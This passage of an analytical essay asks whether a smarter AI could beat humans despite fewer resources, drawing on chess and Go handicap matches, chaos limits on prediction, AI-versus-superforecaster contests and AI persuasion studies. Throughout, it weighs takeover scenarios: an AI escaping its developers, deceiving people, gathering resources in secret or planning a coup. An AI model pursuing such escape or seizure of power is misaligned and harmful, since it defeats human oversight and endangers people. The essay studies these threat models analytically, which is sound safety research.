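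Such an experiment would need roughly 250 games in each half to detect a difference of 5 points, because scores vary by about 28 points a game. At two hours a game, that is about 6,000 hours of human play. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. At that rate, paying the players would cost about $140,000, although top experts might ask for more. The same researchers proposed a follow-up in which Cicero could send only information about moves, but its 5 to 10 games would be too few to detect any but a very large effect of conversation.

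## When skill can outweigh greater resources

The seven powers in Diplomacy start about equally strong, but an AI trying to take control from people would start far behind, because people already have nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority. Chess and Go players have long used handicap games, called odds games in chess, to test how much a lead in skill can make up for a starting deficit. The stronger player starts with less, and when the two players score about equally, the handicap shows how much material the difference in skill can replace.

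### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested this by playing Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. As an amateur rated about 1,100, titotal can expect to score one point in 1.3 million ordinary games against it. Stockfish played at the highest setting on the website Lichess but started each game with one or two pieces missing.

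Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it started without its queen, but won about half without its two bishops. When Stockfish gave up only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. Stockfish won every game when it started without a knight.

The amateur tried to avoid leaving pieces undefended and to trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each side normally starts with 39 points, so Stockfish without its queen has 30, and the amateur leads by 30%. If the players then trade all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the lead grows to 50%.

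A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and usually helps only late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

Extra material in chess also helps strong players more than weak ones. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is a strong master, about 600 when that player is rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 when that player is an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident. Likewise, greater resources would protect people from an AI only to the extent that they used them competently.

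The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting a much smarter AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered. titotal argues that no intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources, and that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a smarter one that had escaped. The first claim is true of chess, where a lone king cannot win. But as titotal concedes, the experiment can't show how large the imbalance would have to be in a real conflict.

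### Playing the opponent instead of the board

Readers of the copy on LessWrong, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. Its developers do not tune it for games with missing pieces, and it assumes the opponent will reply perfectly. One reader pointed to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who gave away his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2,500 on Chess.com.

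Assuming perfect replies is a good policy in an even game. A queen down, however, every move loses against perfect play, so the assumption gives an engine no useful way to choose between them. The two policies can be written like this:

assuming perfect replies: choose the move whose worst outcome is best

playing a fallible opponent: choose the move with the highest sum of (chance of each reply × expected score after it)

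Suppose an engine must either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that its human opponent would overlook 20% of the time. If it gives up the rook, its expected score is 0.02 points. If it allows the checkmate and the opponent overlooks it, the position is level and worth half a point, so the expected score is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 points. The risky move has five times the expected score, but an engine that assumes perfect replies gives up the rook. Uri Blass describes ordinary engines making this choice in a reply to Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

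Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a neural network, has special versions for odds games. They retreat pieces to avoid trades and steer towards pawn structures that people rarely see. According to *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, such a retreat would probably hurt Leela badly against an equally strong engine, but it often works against people. Caleb Bash, another contributor to the Liang discussion, adds that the developers have to limit how far Leela searches to preserve this style of play.

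Some of the gain comes from sound play rather than from tricking people. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that a player with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

### Leela's matches against masters

In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version of Leela 7–3, with Leela starting each game without a knight. The games began at five minutes a side plus three seconds a move, and Navara later agreed to shorter limits to give the program a better chance. He had prepared thoroughly, playing through more than 250 games and settling on a few rules, such as exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*).

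Leela's developers then trained a network specifically for odds games, using knight-odds games between the earlier version and an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. The best earlier result by an engine at this handicap and speed was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. An estimate based on the earlier matches would therefore have been too low about how far skill can make up for a missing knight.

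Longer games were closer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced eight games at knight odds, with an hour a side plus 30 seconds a move. Kaufman's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reported that the grandmaster led 4–3 with one game left, so he could not lose the match.

In 2025 Nakamura lost 14–2 at blitz chess (games of a few minutes a side) to an opponent that started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 when his opponent started without a rook, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, and was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help him more.

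Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which 19 strong players competed in person for prize money. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. Every human winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

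In a public blitz challenge, the chess engine Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2,700, won 20–14 with three minutes plus one second a move.

The table shows the approximate rating at which a human would break even with Leela.

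| What Leela gives up | Human's time | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s a move | 2,600 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 2,400 |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s a move | 2,000 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 2,900 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 2,600 |
| Queen | Blitz | Nearly 2,400 |

Kaufman, who helps run the odds programs, made the estimates for the 90-minute games, and some are weakly supported. Leela's performance rating was only 1,743 in five games without its two knights, but he discounts that result because three of the games were against underrated children. The blitz figure at rook odds is better supported because it comes from 59 games against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

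The two rook rows show how much more time helps the human, who starts with a winning position and has to avoid losing that advantage. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version of Leela won 178 of about 180 very fast games at knight odds and lost none. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people lose at chess largely because they are slower. But Leela's results in Jerusalem came against people who had far more time than it used, so speed is only part of its advantage.

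Leela's developers could prepare it for human mistakes because a huge number of human chess games have been recorded. An AI facing a government in a crisis would have far fewer examples to learn from.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can be given a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before the game. These handicaps can be finer than those in chess, where removing even one piece changes the game a great deal. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* says that the Go program KataGo, running on ordinary home hardware, can give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. This claim is based on one person's experience and isn't supported by match results.

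KataGo's main developer replied that it had little special training for such games. In some of its self-play games, one side could search up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both sides had this information. The stronger side learned to seek positions where a shallower search leads to mistakes. Since the same network played both sides, the weaker side soon learned to avoid any trick that worked too well, so the training favoured general strategies. A program like Leela, trained against imitations of human play, might be able to give more stones.

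Unlike Elo ratings, handicaps can also set a lower limit on how much room there is above human players. If a professional needs four stones to win half their games against KataGo, they would need at least four against the best possible opponent, because that opponent would do no worse than KataGo. The commenter's figure, if correct, is therefore a lower limit for professional Go players.

### Grace's evidence from income and office

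Grace doubts, for different reasons, that intelligence would outweigh other advantages. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems may lack them. She sees no reason to assume that a lead in intelligence will eventually make up for a poor start.

Her evidence comes mostly from differences among people. Someone with an IQ of 130, a level about one person in fifty reaches, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are on average only slightly cleverer than other people, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She also notes that elephants don't rule gnats, or obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do.

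These comparisons have weaknesses. Elephants and gnats rarely compete for the same things, so neither has much reason to rule the other. A reader of Grace's post suggests, without data, that the highest earners probably have IQs above 130, beyond the range that studies usually measure. Income also reflects what other people will pay for someone's work, which may be much less than the work is worth to them.

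Grace suggests that individual brilliance brings small rewards because most of a modern person's power comes from knowledge and institutions built up over generations, and even a very clever person can add or claim only a little of that. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can have drinks delivered from across the oceans. On this view, a single AI as clever as a genius would gain little power by itself. A very large number of AI systems working together would be more like a society, and Grace guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

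Grace uses the 2,000-point range of human chess ratings to answer the possible objection that people are too alike in ability for comparisons among them to show what a much smarter mind could do. Relying on guesses from an online forum, she puts the gap between random moves and amateur play at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range could be anywhere from five times as wide as that gap to somewhat narrower than it. Chess programs also took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur to champion level.

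Her answer shows that people can differ enormously in a skill, but it doesn't settle what the income figures mean. The chess range runs from beginners to champions who have practised for years. The gap in general ability between an IQ of 100 and one of 130 may be much smaller, which may be why the difference in income is modest. Ordinary chess also excludes money, allies and status, which she thinks can outweigh intelligence.

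Odds games test her claim more directly, because a much stronger player starts with fewer resources. Leela can beat most masters after starting without a rook, though not the very best players when they have plenty of time. So a big enough lead in skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, at least when nothing else can influence the result.

### What chess leaves out

A chess player cannot gain new material except by promoting a pawn, but in a real conflict a clever side with few resources could earn money or develop better technology. The richer side could also invest. Grace questions the theory that a party that starts with more control will tend to increase its share, although early leads do tend to grow in StarCraft.

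Chess players cannot recruit allies or hide, but one LessWrong commenter argues that a clever, poorly equipped AI would avoid open conflict, make alliances, deceive people and gather resources in secret. On this view, titotal's scenario, in which people discover the AI early and use all the world's armies against it, would arise only if the AI had planned badly or people had been good at detecting it. A reader of titotal's blog adds that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. titotal agrees that secrets, betrayal and new technology favour the cleverer side, and that generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. But an AI that depended on people for electricity and servers could be at a much greater disadvantage than a chess player without a queen.

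Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks faster still has to wait for its opponent. Another commenter supposes that in the real world a much faster AI might make a thousand moves for every move a human makes.

The rules of a real conflict can change too. One commenter thinks human institutions would be easy to bring down and cites Operation Bernhard, a German scheme in the Second World War to forge British banknotes. Another replies that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes, then issued a more secure note. At first, people would have most of the power to change the rules, and they could also refuse to let AI systems own property, vote or receive wages. Grace imagines a world where they do refuse and AI gains little power as a result, but the systems are so persuasive that people might willingly hand power over.

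## Predicting events: chaos, irreducible error and forecasting contests

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board even when starting without a rook, someone planning a war or a seizure of power has to guess what other people, markets and armies will do next. A cleverer planner therefore gains partly by guessing better. In some physical systems, physics limits how far ahead anyone can predict. No one has calculated a similar limit for political and economic events, but forecasting contests now compare AI with the best human forecasters.

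### Why better measurement buys little time

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for Grace's research group AI Impacts, considers a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. It argues that even this mind could not predict chaotic systems for long, because any uncertainty in them grows exponentially.

The growth rate, usually written λ, determines how long a forecast stays useful:

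T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

If the error doubles every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 a day. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.01 degrees and becomes useless once the error reaches 3 degrees. The forecast lasts ln(300)/0.69, or about 8 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise add ln(1,000)/0.69, or about 10 days. Adding another 10 days requires a further thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in total. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

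Better reasoning does not avoid the problem, because a more accurate model or more careful arithmetic removes only some of the error, much as better initial measurements would. Heninger and Johnson add that some error always remains, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure an atom, and chaos can amplify errors that small until they have visible effects.

Some facts about a chaotic system, such as its averages, can stay predictable. We can't forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but we know that July will probably be warmer than January. A superintelligence might predict these averages better than we do. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

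### Weather and the brain

Weather is their main example. They write that simulations of the weather more than about 10 days ahead do worse than quoting the usual weather for that place and date. Forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily, and they guess that this took exponentially growing computing power.

The formula may even overstate how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, because very small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. Suppose halving the initial error adds a day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, the next halving adds a quarter, and so on. The total gain never exceeds two days, however good the instruments.

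Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted the starting conditions given to the model GraphCast until its forecasts for 2020 matched the actual weather as closely as possible. The error at 10 days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions reduced a different model's error by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments made up for GraphCast's own faults.

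In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that the machine-learning model they tested did not reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show. Taken at face value, the model would wrongly imply that weather can be predicted indefinitely far ahead. Long forecasts from such models are therefore weak evidence that real weather is predictable a month ahead.

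Heninger and Johnson are more cautious about the brain. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some circumstances and regularly in others, and nobody knows which behaviour dominates in the whole brain. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time.

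Nobody has measured a growth rate of error for politics or war, so the formula can't show how close people are to the ceiling there.

### Planning around what nobody can predict

Many readers of the LessWrong copy, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, accepted the physics but denied that it limits what a superintelligence could achieve. One gave the example of pinball, where the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable but an expert keeps it in play by steering it to places where the next shot is easy. Another wrote that people with a trustworthy AI adviser would ask it for a plan rather than for impossible predictions, and that the adviser would choose a plan that did not depend on them.

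A couple who book a hall for their wedding don't need a weather forecast, but the hall may cost more than a garden. In a contest, the safe plan may also be the weaker one. The argument that a robust plan can replace a forecast is strongest where the robust plan gives up little compared with a risky one.

Feedback also reduces the need for foresight. Suppose an object drifts off course and its error doubles every day. Uncorrected, an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 10 metres in ten days. Someone who corrects it to within 1 centimetre every day keeps the error within 2 centimetres indefinitely and needs to see only a day ahead. Ataraxos, the program that beat the Stratego champion, looked 40 turns ahead, then looked again on its next move.

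One reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because a tiny push now has a large effect later. Others replied that nobody can steer a system beyond their ability to predict it, and that opponents who react faster can cancel a small push even if they are much less intelligent. An opponent can also act at random, as good poker players do, which makes a small intervention unlikely to achieve anything. Steering also stops working when contact is lost, and one reader found it mildly reassuring that a person under an AI's influence might recover by going on a nature retreat.

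Those who can keep watching and acting therefore benefit most from feedback. An AI helping to run a ministry could adjust its plans every hour, but an AI with a single chance to escape from its developers could not.

Another commenter objected to treating omniscience and room above human experts as one question. The commenter argued that an AI that imitated ten trillion clever people, each working at 100 times normal speed, would not be omniscient but would be far more capable than we are. The commenter is right, and this limits what we can conclude from the chaos argument, because such an AI could be hopeless at forecasting next month's weather and still far outperform people in engineering.

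### Whether long plans reward intelligence less

In a related 2022 paper, *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra information-processing ability helps a great deal over short horizons but less and less over long ones, because the world becomes too unpredictable for more calculation to help. If so, an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would have no overwhelming advantage over people who decide on strategy themselves and use AI for short tasks such as writing code.

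Under the horizon formula, if errors double daily, a forecaster ten times as precise as a rival can predict about 3.3 days further ahead. If the rival's forecasts are useful for 8 days, the better forecaster has a large advantage on questions about day 10 and almost none on questions about day 30.

Evidence from human forecasters suggests that such limits are not close for many political events. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Better judgment still helped a great deal ten months ahead, at least on the questions in those contests. The study can't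 show whether anyone could do the same 1,500 days ahead.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion also depends on whether a long-term plan requires long-term forecasts. Someone who builds a large business by making one good deal after another never needs to forecast the whole sequence. Their argument is stronger for plans that commit large resources early and can't be changed later, such as designing a warship that will enter service in fifteen years.

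### Facts that no calculation can supply

More computing power doesn't help when chaos makes known facts go out of date, or when the facts are missing from the start. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) illustrate the second problem with an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached answered, and 54.4% of those who did preferred Donald Trump.

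If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, the possible range for the whole population runs from every one of them opposing Trump to every one supporting him:

lowest possible support = 0.014 × 0.544 = 0.8%

highest possible support = 0.014 × 0.544 + 0.986 = 99.4%

(With the exact response rate, the lower figure is 0.7%.) A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. Pollsters get a precise answer by assuming that, once they have adjusted for age, education and so on, people who don't answer think like those who do. If we assume instead that the two groups differ by at most 5 points, support lies between about 49.5% and 59.3%, so we still can't tell whether Trump had a majority. Only different data, such as a follow-up study of people who hadn't answered, or a believable assumption about those people can narrow the range.

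The same problem affects every question about what a decision would cause. If a patient took one drug, we can't observe what would have happened with the other. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will be better than people at finding believable assumptions, partly because machine-learning researchers usually fill the gaps by assuming that data are missing at random. They do not rule out that a different kind of AI could do better.

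Their logic is sound, but it limits calculation from existing data more than it limits planners. A cleverer investigator can think of a new source of data or design a better experiment, and people differ a great deal in these skills. Dominitz and Manski also judge AI by how the researchers who build it work. A language model that has read their own work can apply their bounds as well as a textbook reader can, but no one has tested whether it would be better than an expert at judging which assumptions are believable.

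### How to score a forecaster

Contests usually score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. Statisticians split it into three parts:

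Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster gives 60 events a 20% chance each and another 40 events a 60% chance each. Six events in the first group happen and 24 in the second, so 30 of the 100 happen in total.

- Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. It is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the score for answering 30% every time.
- Calibration error measures whether events given a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. The first group happened only 10% of the time and the second was exactly right, so the error is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.006.
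- Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06.

The score is 0.006 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.156. Perfect calibration would improve it only to 0.15. To improve it further, the forecaster has to gain resolution by learning something that distinguishes the cases.

The third part, uncertainty, differs from irreducible error because forecasters can score below it. Someone who knew every outcome in advance would have a resolution of 0.21 and a score of 0. The lowest achievable score lies somewhere between 0 and the best score anyone has reached, and it depends on how much resolution the available facts allow. A Brier score alone therefore can't show how much forecasters could still improve.

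### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the comparison with teams in particular, and with people who have simple automated tools. They published this in 2025, when superforecasters still had a clear lead. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, as the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

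ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program writes dataset questions from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events, so they test political judgment better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that AI would catch up around November 2026. But in July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model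 to weigh their reasoning. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

The overall difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was tiny. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

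The superforecasters' predictions in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute has not collected any since. The newest AI systems and the superforecasters therefore answered entirely different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving programs with human results from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Leads on the preliminary leaderboard can also disappear. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, and three had dropped below them by April.

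A more basic problem affects the market questions. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given. After correcting for the number of tests, none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that both are about as good as the market.

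A test on past questions gave a different result. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI method that, across 400 questions, significantly beat a baseline built from crowd estimates and historical averages. The method scored 71.0 on an adjusted scale where the superforecasters' median is 70.9. When questions are about past events, however, a search may turn up the answer. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* concluded that claims of parity up to then had not been tested rigorously enough to rule out such leaks or chance.

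### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a live comparison that avoids the frozen baseline. In each season, about ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer the same new questions as AI bots. The ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, form a team. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

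A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 41% against 50%. The table gives average scores per question from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last range is an estimate based on the significance level Wilson reports.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% range |
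|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year, then almost closed the gap with the professionals. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots trailed on the 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and the 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but led on the numerical ones (3.47), though these samples are small. The professionals had three days for each question and could confer, while each bot had an hour and a half.

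The best individual people still had a small lead over the bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, while people took third and fourth. Some questions were political, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that two weeks before the end, the leading bot had 661 points and the best human 621. De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

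The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because a single win over a large field may be luck. Metaculus's standard score also averages accuracy over the whole time a question is open, which probably favours a program that can update every forecast daily. The best AI came third in the previous Cup.

### Whether people are near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds as literally worded, since no AI has reliably beaten a team of good human forecasters. But none of these contests publishes separate results for geopolitical questions, and the spring questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to the global temperature in March. Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on the view that people are already close to the irreducible error. If so, AI forecasting should stop improving at about its current level, and the next few seasons will test that.

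Equal scores give one way to check the explanation now. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities a and b, and we average them. Whatever happens,

Brier score of the average = average of the two scores − (a − b)²/4

So if two equally accurate forecasters disagree, their average beats both of them, and neither can be at the limit. The professionals and the bots do disagree. In spring 2026 their scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, as they would if one gave 60% and the other 50% to what happened. Averaging two forecasts 10 percentage points apart improves the Brier score by 0.0025, about an eighth of the 0.020 by which superforecasters led the best AI in the institute's earlier report. The room for improvement is at least this large, because both sides may share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

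Combining bots also improved their scores. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals in the spring, while teams of two to ten scored about −2, so the best bot was making avoidable mistakes. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

Human and AI forecasters read mostly the same public news, which may be why they are similarly accurate. If so, new information would raise the limit they share. The Hindustan Times describes how Mantic, a British start-up, gives its AI specialised data from behind paywalls. AI developers can also repeat a forecast, which people cannot do, by wiping a program's memory, giving it only the news available before a past event, and testing whether different instructions would have produced a better forecast.

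### Questions the contests leave out

Someone trying to win a conflict needs to know what will happen if they act in a certain way, but ordinary forecasting contests only test predictions of what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if the Democrats win, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

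Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a planner. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy may follow its victory without the victory having caused it. This is Dominitz and Manski's missing data problem again, because nobody sees the economy that the other party would have produced. The institute's researchers are trying to avoid this problem with Freeciv, a strategy computer game. They can check causal forecasts directly by reloading a saved game, changing one decision and watching what differs. However, skill at Freeciv may not carry over to real governments.

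Long-range forecasts are almost untested, since few researchers want to wait decades for a result. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly for events with few precedents, including an attempt to take over the world.

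### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose a port strike would cost a company $1 million, and moving its goods in advance would avoid that loss but cost $200,000. The company should move them if the chance of a strike is above 20%. Revising its estimate from 5% to 8% would not change the decision, while revising it from 18% to 22% would, but would save only $20,000 on average because the expected costs of the two choices are almost equal near the threshold.

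If a precaution is equally likely to cost anything from zero to the full loss it would prevent, a forecaster's errors cost, on average, half the Brier score times that loss, compared with knowing the outcome. Before the July results, Good Judgment put superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059. The difference of 0.020 is worth an average of 1% of the amount at risk, or $10,000 per decision when $1 million is at risk.

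A small forecasting advantage is worth much more to someone who can bet repeatedly. If a bettor splits her money between yes and no in proportion to her own probabilities, at odds that match a rival's probabilities, each result multiplies her money by the ratio in the Metaculus formula. An average lead of 1 point, which is too small to detect in a season, would typically multiply her money by about 2.7 over 100 bets, ignoring fees. With the spread of 18 points per question seen in the spring, she would be ahead about 71% of the time after 100 bets and about 96% of the time after 1,000.

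The odds move against a successful bettor, and the reported profits are hard to interpret. The company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in the site's history. The second result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because it was selected from a very large number of bettors.

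In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers of AI forecasts. They make many bets and can act fast. A group planning a coup has one decision to make, and a 1% better forecast would rarely change it. The group would gain much from foresight only if it knew something important that its opponents had missed, such as which generals would refuse to fire on a crowd.

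## Persuasion and elections

In Diplomacy, humans were about twice as good at persuading people as Cicero, a program from 2022. Since then, language models have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers at persuasion in text conversations. It is less clear how much this advantage matters in an election, or when the listener stands to lose by agreeing.

### The prediction about self-interest

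In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people, especially teams, at forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

The condition about self-interest matters because in most experiments the listener gives up little or nothing. In some tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an evaluation of language models, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others they could give up a £20 bonus, but the money went to charity, and people often give to charity without any pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from such results whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

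### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each listener a human or AI partner without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

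AI systems instructed to argue from information moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat did. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for a group of ordinary online workers, who could win £10. The "tournament winners" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

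| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable facts, but their improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance.

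No individual did reliably better than the AI either. Of 318 estimates for 275 people, only three were nominally above the AI's average, while luck alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as good as the AI. As with the game programs, the AI's lead is a lower bound on the headroom, so in text conversations with strangers, the best human persuaders were at least four points short of what is possible.

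### Speed and the number of facts

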